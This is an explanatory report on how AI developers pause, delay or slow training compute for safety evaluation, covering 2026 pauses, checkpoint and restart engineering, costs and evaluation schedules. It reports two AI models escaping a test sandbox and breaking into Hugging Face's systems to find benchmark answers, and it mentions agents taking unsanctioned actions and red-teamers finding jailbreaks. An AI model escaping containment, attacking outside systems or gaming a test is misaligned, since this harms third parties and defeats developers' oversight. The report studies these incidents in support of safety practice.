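# Pausing and Slowing AI Computing for Safety Evaluation: Scheduling and Incentives

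## What is paused, and why evaluations need time

AI developers train and run their models on compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. A developer can stop, delay or slow some of this computing so that safety work can finish before a model becomes more capable or reaches more people. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, both did this in 2026.

Much of the work that needs time is safety evaluation, which tests whether a model has dangerous abilities (such as breaking into well-protected computer systems), whether it tends to act against its instructions, and whether its safeguards work. An evaluation gate is a point in development that a developer may not pass until specified evaluations are complete. These evaluations take time and use compute that could do other work, and a developer that waits for them may fall behind rivals that do not.

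### One model, from pretraining to release

Researchers begin work on a new model with small experiments to find out which ideas deserve a large run. The next stage is pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls it the most expensive and time-consuming stage of building a language model. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows, in which the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and learns from its scores. Internal use begins when the developer's own staff give the model real work, which may include research on its successor. The last stage is release to customers. Running a trained model, whether for staff or for customers, is called inference.

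Developers can pause at any of these points, and in 2026 they paused at most of them. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model. OpenAI halted RL on models it meant to release. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* mentions a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) that Anthropic withheld from full internal use, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* covers a hold on general release. Developers can also pause between using a model internally and building the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones.

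How much work a pause delays depends on what the compute is used for. AI companies use it for capability research, safety research and serving customers. Capability research includes everything that makes models more capable: training, experiments and research done by the models themselves. The fraction of compute that goes to each use is its compute share. Companies rarely publish these shares, so most figures are outside estimates. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing, estimates that OpenAI's fleet was equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Over that year, roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development (R&D) and half to serving its products.

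Within the R&D half, the final training run that produces a named model accounts for a small share of spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. They estimated 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclose their R&D compute spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, which would make final runs about 7% of the combined total.

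These figures measure spending and have wide error bars. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the actual calculations is probably higher. Even so, a developer that stops only its final run keeps most of its R&D compute and can use it for experiments that improve the run before it starts. Anthropic has acknowledged this about its own delay, and UA.News noted that smaller research continues there and will offset part of the lost time. Neither Epoch AI's split nor Denain and Wu's separates safety research from capability research, so outsiders can't tell from them how much compute a paused developer has moved from one to the other.

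### Pause, delay and throttle

A pause fully stops a stated activity, either for a limited time or until the developer meets a condition. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. Pauses can also be short and automatic. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes new monitoring at OpenAI that alerts staff to worrying model activity and halts the work if they cannot resolve the alert within 30 minutes.

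A delay postpones an activity that has not yet begun. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a shift of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The title uses the word "paused", although the run had not started. One commenter asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Delays are especially open to this doubt because an outsider sees only that the start date moved.

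Throttling an activity means letting it continue with less compute or at a lower speed. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would slow development of its then-unreleased model Astra until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) uses both "slow down" and "pause" for this decision. The difference matters for safety because a throttled model keeps becoming more capable, though more slowly, while a paused model stays as it is.

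### What a stop leaves running

Holding back a release keeps a model away from customers and from people who would misuse it, but the developer and its staff still have it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity benchmark they were taking. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had recently been released. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI said it never intended to release, so a check before release would not have caught it. In August OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

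The models in that breach broke out during an evaluation, so a developer that pauses everything except its evaluations is still doing one of the dangerous activities.

Stopping training leaves a different gap, because existing models stay in use. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued while OpenAI's largest planned RL runs were on hold in August. Halting the training of a successor would not have affected the prototype, so OpenAI had to deactivate it, encrypt it and cut off its researchers' access to it.

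### Where the time goes

OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that its model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level of the company's own risk scale. On 7 August 2026, it said that it could not rule them out. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met that level: with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. New kinds of model can take longer to evaluate. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei recalled that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties.

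Evaluators spend weeks testing one fixed version of a model. If training continues during that time, their results describe an outdated version, and the newer one may have abilities the tests did not find. This is the technical reason to stop training, or at least slow it, while the tests run.

The compute bill for such work looks modest compared with the time it takes. Outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used, at a guess, between $4 million and $15 million of compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026. At that rate, it spends $15 million in less than three hours. A thorough programme of evaluations could cost far more than this investigation, but a developer probably loses more by falling behind its competitors. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading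 US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Three purposes of a stop

Announcements tend to run together three purposes that call for different lengths of stop and different tests for when to resume.

A developer may pause until an evaluation produces a result. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for this purpose, while smaller runs and evaluations were meant to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as the company put it in a quote published in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Alignment is the match between what a model tries to do and what its developers intend. If the evidence is bad, the run should stay on hold, but the purpose is no longer to finish an evaluation.

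A pause can also give developers time to make repairs. During the two-week RL pause, OpenAI's staff hardened the company's research environments, attacked them to find weak points, and extended the monitoring. A pause of this kind should end when the repairs withstand attack. A reassuring test of the model's abilities would not have shortened this one, because the fault was in the systems around the model.

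The aim may also be to give safety research time to catch up. Research has no natural end date, so someone has to choose one, and the extra time does little good unless people and compute are moved to the research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic moved dozens of people from its RL, pretraining and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was shifting well over 100 toward such work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes a broader aim. He says developers may have to pace themselves so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

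Anthropic's delay is for both repair and research. The main reasons Amodei gave were the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the quality of its alignment. The company may extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress by January, so it decides for itself whether that condition is met. Repair may require taking parts of a data centre offline, but evaluation and much safety research need the newest model running. Anthropic's 14-day wait therefore exempts safety work, which can begin as soon as the company approves a model for internal use.

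### The letters of 2023 and 2026

The best-known early call for a stop is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). Its signatories called on every AI lab to stop training models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for six months or longer. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. Governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. Of the three purposes, this is closest to time for research. The signatories did not name an evaluation whose result would end the pause.

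More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the labs did not stop. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder and the letter's organiser, said this was because executives were caught in a "race to the bottom" (The Guardian, 2023).

Employees of the AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprinted the text with 1,224 signatures. An early count found 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind lab. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down. They argued that the effort was needed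 because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

There is less agreement on what pacing would involve. Pacing, as opposed to racing at full speed, means keeping development slow enough for safety work to keep up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, found the term vague and proposed a conditional version. Analysts would first set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, incentives would steer its compute and staff away from that research and towards customers, new applications or safety work.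 Under this version, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) similarly argued for slowing AI development but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The evidence available

Four kinds of evidence are relevant to these proposals. Engineers can measure how quickly a large computing job stops and restarts, and how much that costs. Researchers can work out how long evaluations took from the dates in published records. The stops of 2026 provide case studies, though most of what is known about them comes from what the companies involved chose to disclose. Economic models show how a delay would affect risk and competition if their assumptions hold.

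Each stop in 2026 was one company's decision, made at a time it chose, and no comparable company carried on under the same conditions, so the stops were not controlled trials. Nolan reported in September that some in the industry saw the summer's training pauses as a direct result of the July letter. But both companies had also just seen their own models break into other people's systems, and two cases are too few to separate the letter's influence from that of the break-ins.

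## Stopping, restarting and slowing large computing jobs

Large training runs stop and restart many times before they finish, mostly because hardware fails. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI computing. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). That paper, from Lablup, a maker of software for managing GPU clusters, also contains detailed measurements from a smaller run.

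Engineers also stop runs on purpose to change code or data. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,582 manual restarts in three months across the company's training jobs, 17% of all recorded incidents. A developer that pauses for safety can use the same procedure, though leaving the job off for weeks would be unusual.

### What goes into a checkpoint

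At each training step, thousands of GPUs process their shares of the data, combine their results, and apply the same update to the model. Because each step needs results from every GPU, one failed GPU can halt the whole job. To resume it, engineers need a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything the next step depends on.

A checkpoint holds the model's weights and the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that decides how far to change each weight. That state includes running averages of earlier updates. The checkpoint also records the position in the training data, so that the resumed run doesn't repeat or skip text. The optimizer's state makes checkpoints large. Wan and colleagues put the memory needs of Adam, a common optimizer, at six times those of the weights. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500 gigabytes for a complete checkpoint of Llama 2 70B. Lablup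 measured about 1,300 gigabytes for Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters.

To save a checkpoint, each GPU copies its part of the training state into its server's ordinary memory, and the server sends it over a network to shared storage. On the Solar Open run, a save took about 18 seconds in the longest phase of training, and the GPUs briefly stopped computing. Newer systems hardly interrupt the GPUs. On 16,384 GPUs, Wan and colleagues cut the stall per save from 13 seconds to 0.02 seconds by copying the state during gaps in the training traffic and keeping backups in the memory of other servers. Such backups speed up a restart a few minutes later, but a developer that pauses for weeks and gives up the servers needs a copy in permanent storage.

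### Stopping and coming back

A planned stop wastes very little work because engineers can save first. The Solar Open run ended abnormally 23 times, losing an average of 0.98 hours of training each time. When operators stopped it just after a save, it lost three to six minutes, while unexpected failures long after the last save lost two to three hours. Software can also write a checkpoint at the moment of failure. *PHOENIX* (2026) compares recovery methods and reports that the job then repeats at most one small batch of data. OpenAI's automatic halt gives staff 30 minutes to resolve an alert, which is plenty of time for a save that takes seconds.

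Coming back takes longer. Zhao and colleagues timed the steps of a typical recovery:

1. The system notices the failure, which can take ten minutes at the default setting. A planned stop skips this step.
2. The scheduler, the software that assigns machines to jobs, finds servers and sets up the software on them. This takes minutes.
3. The GPUs re-establish their connections to one another, which took about 1,000 seconds on 2,048 GPUs in an earlier system.
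4. The servers fetch the training data and the checkpoint, and each GPU loads its part of the model. This takes minutes more.

Running some of these steps at the same time and simplifying the connections cut recovery time from about 1,000 seconds to 29 on a 128-GPU cluster.

How long a job takes to restart depends on how much of its setup the developer kept in place. *MoFa* (2025) distinguishes restarts of a single process, of the faulty part of a job and of the whole job. Wan and colleagues compared putting a whole job back in the queue with a "hot update", which changes the code but leaves the machines and their software in place. On 16,384 GPUs, requeuing took 768 seconds and the hot update took 65. A developer that lends its chips to other work during a pause would probably have to requeue the job.

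Restarts have gone less well in production than in these tests. On the Solar Open run, loading alone took an average of 33 minutes, although the servers used only about a fifth of the storage system's maximum read speed. Only four of 12 series of automatic retries got the run going again, and manual recovery succeeded 12.5% of the time. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without. Many of these attempts followed hardware faults, so a healthy job should restart more easily. But all of them came soon after the job stopped, and a pause of several weeks could make restarting harder because a cluster's software and machines can change a good deal in that time.

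Engineers then have to confirm that the run has resumed correctly. They usually check the loss, a running measure of the model's prediction errors. After a manual restart, ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several steps, train through them again and check that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit. If they suspect a faulty machine, they have every machine run one training step on the same fixed input and compare the outputs. A run that resumes on a different number of chips will usually fail an exact-match test even if nothing is wrong, because the chips add up their results in a different order.

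Fast recovery can keep these interruptions from taking up much of a run. ByteDance kept up to 97% of the elapsed time productive in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

### The Young–Daly rule

Frequent saves take up time, but with infrequent ones a failure destroys more work. The Young–Daly rule gives the interval that balances the two losses:

T = √(2δM)

Here T is the time between checkpoints, δ is the time one save takes, and M is the mean time between failures. The run spends a fraction δ/T of its time saving. A failure occurs, on average, halfway through an interval, so the run loses T/2 of work in every period M, which is a fraction T/(2M) of its time. The total fraction lost to saving and failures is smallest when the two fractions are equal, which gives T² = 2δM.

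On the Solar Open run, δ was 18 seconds and M was 56.2 hours, so the best interval was about 45 minutes. The engineers saved every 133.5 minutes during the main phase. Lablup puts the combined loss at 2.2% of training time, compared with about 1.3% if they had saved every 45 minutes. In *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) derived a version that includes R, the time a job needs to recover: T = δ + √(2(M + R)δ + δ²). Using the 33-minute loading time as R changes the best interval by less than a minute. Both versions assume that failures are random and evenly spread over time, but real failures are not.

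M shrinks as clusters grow. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) shows that for N identical parts, M is one part's mean time between failures divided by N. The Llama 3 run was interrupted every 3.1 hours on average, so with an 18-second save the rule would give an interval of between ten and eleven minutes. *Checkmate* (2025) uses a 30-minute interval instead, at which each failure on 16,384 GPUs destroys an average of 4,096 GPU-hours of work. The lost work is worth as much as $15 million over the whole run, or about $36,000 per failure. An emergency stop without a save would cost roughly the same as one failure.

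The rule stops being useful at extreme scale. *SPARe* (2026) simulates a system of 600,000 H100s with a failure every five minutes, a one-minute save and a one-hour restart. The rule gives a save interval of about three minutes, but a job that restarted in full after every failure would hardly advance at any interval. Engineers avoid this by restarting only the part that failed. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), researchers at Meta and elsewhere divide the cluster into groups that each train a copy of the model, and the healthy groups continue while a failed one recovers. This cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised productive training time from 44% to 80%.

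The rule applies only to failures. How often to stop for an evaluation depends on how quickly the model's abilities change, which the next section discusses.

### Reinforcement learning

RL is harder to stop cleanly because several kinds of work run at once. Copies of the model attempt tasks, which is inference, and many attempts wait for results from live tools such as a code environment or a search engine. A separate part of the job, the trainer, updates the weights using the scored attempts. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attempts take about 80% of post-training time on reasoning tasks and about half on tool-use tasks. A stop therefore interrupts many attempts before they finish, and a checkpoint of the trainer doesn't contain them.

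*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a system that can pause and resume a model's text generation during training. The system logs each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it. When another job needs the chips, the system pauses generation and saves the model's working memory for each unfinished answer, so that the model can later continue where it stopped. If unfinished answers were restarted from scratch, short answers would make up too much of the training data because they are more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model would learn to write shorter answers.

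The tool environments need saving too. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes running DeepSeek's sandboxes on separate machines, so that files and running programs survive when the training job loses its GPUs. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, describes taking snapshots of each environment's memory and files during an attempt. *Belayer* (2026) restores an environment's files and running state to the point the attempt had reached.

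The trainer is the easy part of the job to stop and restart. Saving after every RL step adds little time, because a step can last minutes or even hours and the GPUs wait less than five seconds for the save. Chen and colleagues tested recovery by killing the trainer once in every tenth of a run. When their system restarted only the trainer, over 80% of the time stayed productive, compared with 60% when the whole job restarted. The model's scores followed similar trends with and without these failures, but did not match exactly, partly because finished attempts reached the trainer in a different order.

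These systems keep as much running as possible, but a safety stop can require the opposite. In Chen and colleagues' design, the model keeps attempting tasks while the trainer is down, so a developer who halts only the trainer leaves the model acting in its sandboxes. OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox in July. A full stop also has to halt generation and freeze or close the sandboxes, and one unit of DeepSeek's platform runs about 380,000 of them at its peak. Snapshots let investigators inspect what an agent did, but they can't undo anything it did outside the sandbox.

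### Giving way to other work

The closest everyday equivalent of a safety pause is preemption, in which a scheduler takes chips from a healthy job and gives them to a more urgent one. On DeepSeek's cluster, any task may lose its chips at any time. Customer demand often causes preemption. Where training and inference share a cluster, training loses chips when the inference service needs capacity. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 24-hour record from Amazon's cloud with 127 preemptions.

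An interrupted job loses the work done since its last checkpoint, waits in the queue, and then needs time to set up and process data again, according to *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026). *OAK* (2026) states that the overhead of resuming grows with the size of the model, although its tests used a simulated cluster of 12 GPUs and a real one of four. Schedulers can reduce the lost work by interrupting jobs that have just saved a checkpoint. WeChat-YATT, a training system described in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), tries to save an extra checkpoint when an online service reclaims its chips.

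A job may restart with fewer chips than it had when its state was saved, or with a different arrangement of them. The software then has to divide the saved state differently before training can continue. A developer that moves its training chips to customers for two weeks would face the same task when training resumed.

### Slowing a job without stopping it

The most direct way to slow a training run is to remove chips. When a run consists of groups that each train a copy of the model, engineers can remove some groups and let the others continue. Removing half the groups should roughly halve the speed. The 100,000-GPU system already runs with fewer groups for a short time whenever one fails, and its designers found no meaningful loss of accuracy in the resulting model.

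Operators can also slow a job by lowering the power or clock limits on its chips. A GPU's clock rate sets how many operations it can perform per second, and a power cap lowers that rate. The limit should apply to every GPU in a training run, because the GPUs wait for one another and one slow server leaves the rest partly idle. Wan and colleagues saw the effect by accident when a diagnostic tool removed a clock setting, which made the GPUs run slower than intended and reduced training efficiency.

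Inference needs no checkpoint, and a developer can throttle it by accepting only a fixed number of requests or tokens per minute from each user. Requests over the limit wait or fail. Limiting internal use in the same way would slow the developer's own researchers and their AI agents. DeepSeek's sandbox platform similarly gives each project a quota of resources. An agent may create subprojects but can't give them more than the parent project has, so it can't get around its limit by starting more projects.

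### Tests of cutting power on demand

Electricity companies want data centres that can use less power when demand peaks, and field tests show that AI clusters can do this. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes the best-documented test, which used 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. In each event, the cluster had to cut its power by 25% from its average load, hold the cut for three hours, and take 15 minutes to ramp down and up. It also had to stay below its earlier level afterwards, so that jobs catching up did not cause a new peak. A second exercise imitated an emergency in California in August 2020, when the grid operator had to shed load after a power plant failed.

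The cluster met both targets, and its jobs stayed within minimum service levels, but this doesn't show how much work each job lost. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), by Emerald AI, Nvidia, Oracle, National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute, covers a later test on a 130-kilowatt cluster. Software made both rapid and sustained cuts in power use while protecting priority jobs. Several of these organisations would benefit from the technology.

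Some of this applies to safety stops. Operators can slow a live cluster to a set level within minutes and bring it back smoothly. The rule against catching up is also useful, because a developer that returns from a pause with extra chips could make up much of the lost time unless the terms of the pause prevent it.

A grid operator, however, cares how much power a data centre draws, not which computation uses it. If the most advanced training run counts as a priority job, it can continue at full speed while less urgent work absorbs the entire cut. A policy of slowing computation for safety must therefore specify which job to slow. The tests also involved only 256 GPUs for three hours, which provides little evidence about slowing 100,000 GPUs for two weeks, and a 25% cut is far from a complete stop.

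### What idle chips cost

The direct cost of a pause is roughly the number of idle chips times the hours they stand idle times the price per chip-hour. Pausing 100,000 chips for 14 days idles them for 33.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $67.2 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

That price was about right for an H100 in January 2026 but is now out of date. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Silicon Data figures of close to $3 an hour for H100 rental by August and $5.50 to $5.80 for the newer B200. Prices kept rising. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), also on iXBT, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* give different percentages from the same data provider, but both show large increases since January. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists on-demand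 prices at the cloud company Nebius from 1 October, according to a customer notice that users shared online.

| Chip and price basis | Price per chip-hour | 100,000 chips idle for 14 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original assumption | $2.00 | $67.2 million |
| H100, market rate in August 2026 | about $3.00 | about $101 million |
| H100, Nebius from October 2026 | $4.50 | $151.2 million |
| B200, Nebius from October 2026 | $8.50 | $285.6 million |
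| B300, Nebius from October 2026 | $9.50 | $319.2 million |

The costs in the Nebius rows are probably too high for a large developer, which would rent under long contracts at lower rates or own its chips. A developer that owns its chips has already paid for them and saves some electricity when they are idle. For that developer, the rental price measures the income it gives up.

Restarting adds little to any of these costs. If it took 3.3 hours, the median downtime for manual recovery on the Solar Open cluster, the extra cost for all 100,000 chips at $4.50 per chip-hour would be about $1.5 million, or 1% of the idle cost. A larger cluster could take longer to restart, but even a full day would add only about $11 million.

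The cost of a pause changes much more if the developer uses the chips to serve customers instead of leaving them idle. Suppose it moves a share s of the chips to customers and earns a fraction v of the rental price on them, after the extra costs of serving those customers. The net cost is then the idle cost multiplied by (1 − sv). If the chips earn 75% of the rental price, a pause on H100s at $4.50 per chip-hour falls from $151.2 million to about $60 million with 80% of the chips moved, or to $94.5 million with half of them moved. These shares are illustrative, since developers don't usually publish what they earn from customers per chip-hour. The rise in rental prices suggests demand for the capacity, and 100,000 H100s would be only about 6% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

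A developer can stop a run, restart it and use cluster logs to estimate the bill in advance, but it can't estimate the competitive loss from those logs. The interruptions they record last minutes or hours and happen to every developer, so they don't show what happens when one company stops for weeks and its rivals continue. Estimating that loss requires assumptions about how fast rivals move and what a lead is worth, which belong with the economics of pausing.

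## How long safety evaluations take and when to schedule them

Engineers can usually stop and restart a large training job within hours, so the length of a pause for evaluation depends mainly on how long the evaluation takes. Published examples range from a few days to about a month. METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation that tests whether models could cause harm by acting on their own, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release. OpenAI's assessment of Astra took 25 days. Other outside reviewers have had more than 20 working days, less than a week, or no access before release.

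### Automated tests, red-teaming and human trials

In an automated test, a model attempts set tasks and software scores the results. Many attempts can run at once, so these tests go quickly if enough chips are free. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) carried out 122 cyber test runs in four days in July 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators then have to work out what the agents did, which can take longer than the runs. AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps them follow an agent's work and decide what to investigate closely.

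Evaluators can save time by giving the model less compute per task, but the model may then look weaker than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model's safeguards, takes longer as the safeguards improve. Red-teamers at the AI Security Institute used to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, within minutes, but after several model generations they needed several hours, Computer Weekly reported. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that, for some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Another 40-fold rise would turn four hours of work into 160, or four working weeks. The institute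 has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so a short attempt that fails is poor evidence of safety.

Trials with human participants measure how much a model helps people, for instance whether novices using the model get further on a laboratory task than a similar group without it. Extra chips do little to shorten such a trial, because the organisers have to recruit participants, who then have to do the laboratory work. Few durations have been published. A developer that allows a month for a whole assessment would probably have to run the trial on an earlier version of the model and argue that the result carries over to the new one.

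Some automated tests also use human working time as their scale. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so even a finished evaluation can leave the result uncertain by a factor of almost five.

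### What the dates leave out

The time between an outside evaluator's access date and the model's release date is the longest that an evaluation before release could have lasted. The dates don't show how many people worked on the evaluation, how much compute they used, or whether the developer kept training the model in the meantime. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, and companies give it access and tokens. The number of tokens matters a lot if AISI is right about tests that use little compute.

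A four-week evaluation may also cover only some of the risks. METR did not assess GPT-5's alignment or its usefulness to someone building a biological weapon. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Evaluators sometimes have to wait for a safe place to run their tests. In August 2026, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured environments first, but a significant number of workloads stayed paused until they could be moved too. Calendar time includes such waits, so it overstates the time spent testing.

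After testing, safety teams need time to interpret the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting biological and chemical evaluations, calls for developers to state how long their teams had to do this before release. To get full credit, a developer must give a rough figure, such as a number of days. Some past releases allowed only hours or days for interpretation. If developers published these figures, outsiders could distinguish this time from the time spent testing.

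### What triggers an evaluation

Developers set out their plans for managing severe risks in safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of these frameworks and finds that evaluations typically take place during training, before deployment and after deployment, which leaves the exact timing open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 0% for evaluation frequency because it had not tied its tests to growth in compute or to fixed periods. The developer had written only that it typically repeats evaluations as a model "nears or completes training".

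| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | Anthropic, 2023 to early 2026: every fourfold increase | Gains from better tools and prompting |
| Elapsed time | Anthropic: every three months, later every six | A rapid rise between two dates |
| Capability threshold | OpenAI: "Critical" level requires safeguards during development | A crossing that nobody has tested for |
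| Internal use | OpenAI, 2026: safety review before staff use a model | Dangers during training |
| Release | OpenAI, 2026: safety review before external use | Dangers during training and internal use |

With a compute trigger, tests get further apart as a long run continues. If the run proceeds at constant speed and the first test comes on day 5, the next two fall on days 20 and 80, each after a fourfold increase in total compute. A calendar trigger adds tests during these gaps. It also ensures that a finished model is tested again if it improves because people have found better ways to use it.

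A capability threshold can determine which safeguards a developer needs, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

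Internal use has more recently become a trigger for safety evaluation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mainly to models deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades human oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach was still in testing and would not yet have reached either review.

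### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best record of a developer trying to keep to a fixed schedule. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch other improvements. Effective compute is roughly the compute needed to produce the same model without better training methods.

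Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning. For autonomy, it planned tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the warning. Anthropic aimed to set its warning thresholds a factor of six in effective compute below the level that concerned it, so that training could continue during the tests.

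Suppose a model falls just short of the alarm at one test. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold, which leaves it a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, below the danger level. Evaluators then have until effective compute grows by another 50%. On a run at constant speed with unchanged methods, that takes 30 days if the run is 60 days old at the second test, but five days if it is ten days old.

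In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that in one area it had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. Some tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late, which it said had improved the results. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed buffer and lengthened the calendar interval to six months, because the three-month schedule had pushed staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable.

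In the 2023 version, Anthropic also committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In 2025 it still committed to pausing pretraining if a new model became as capable as one that needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place.

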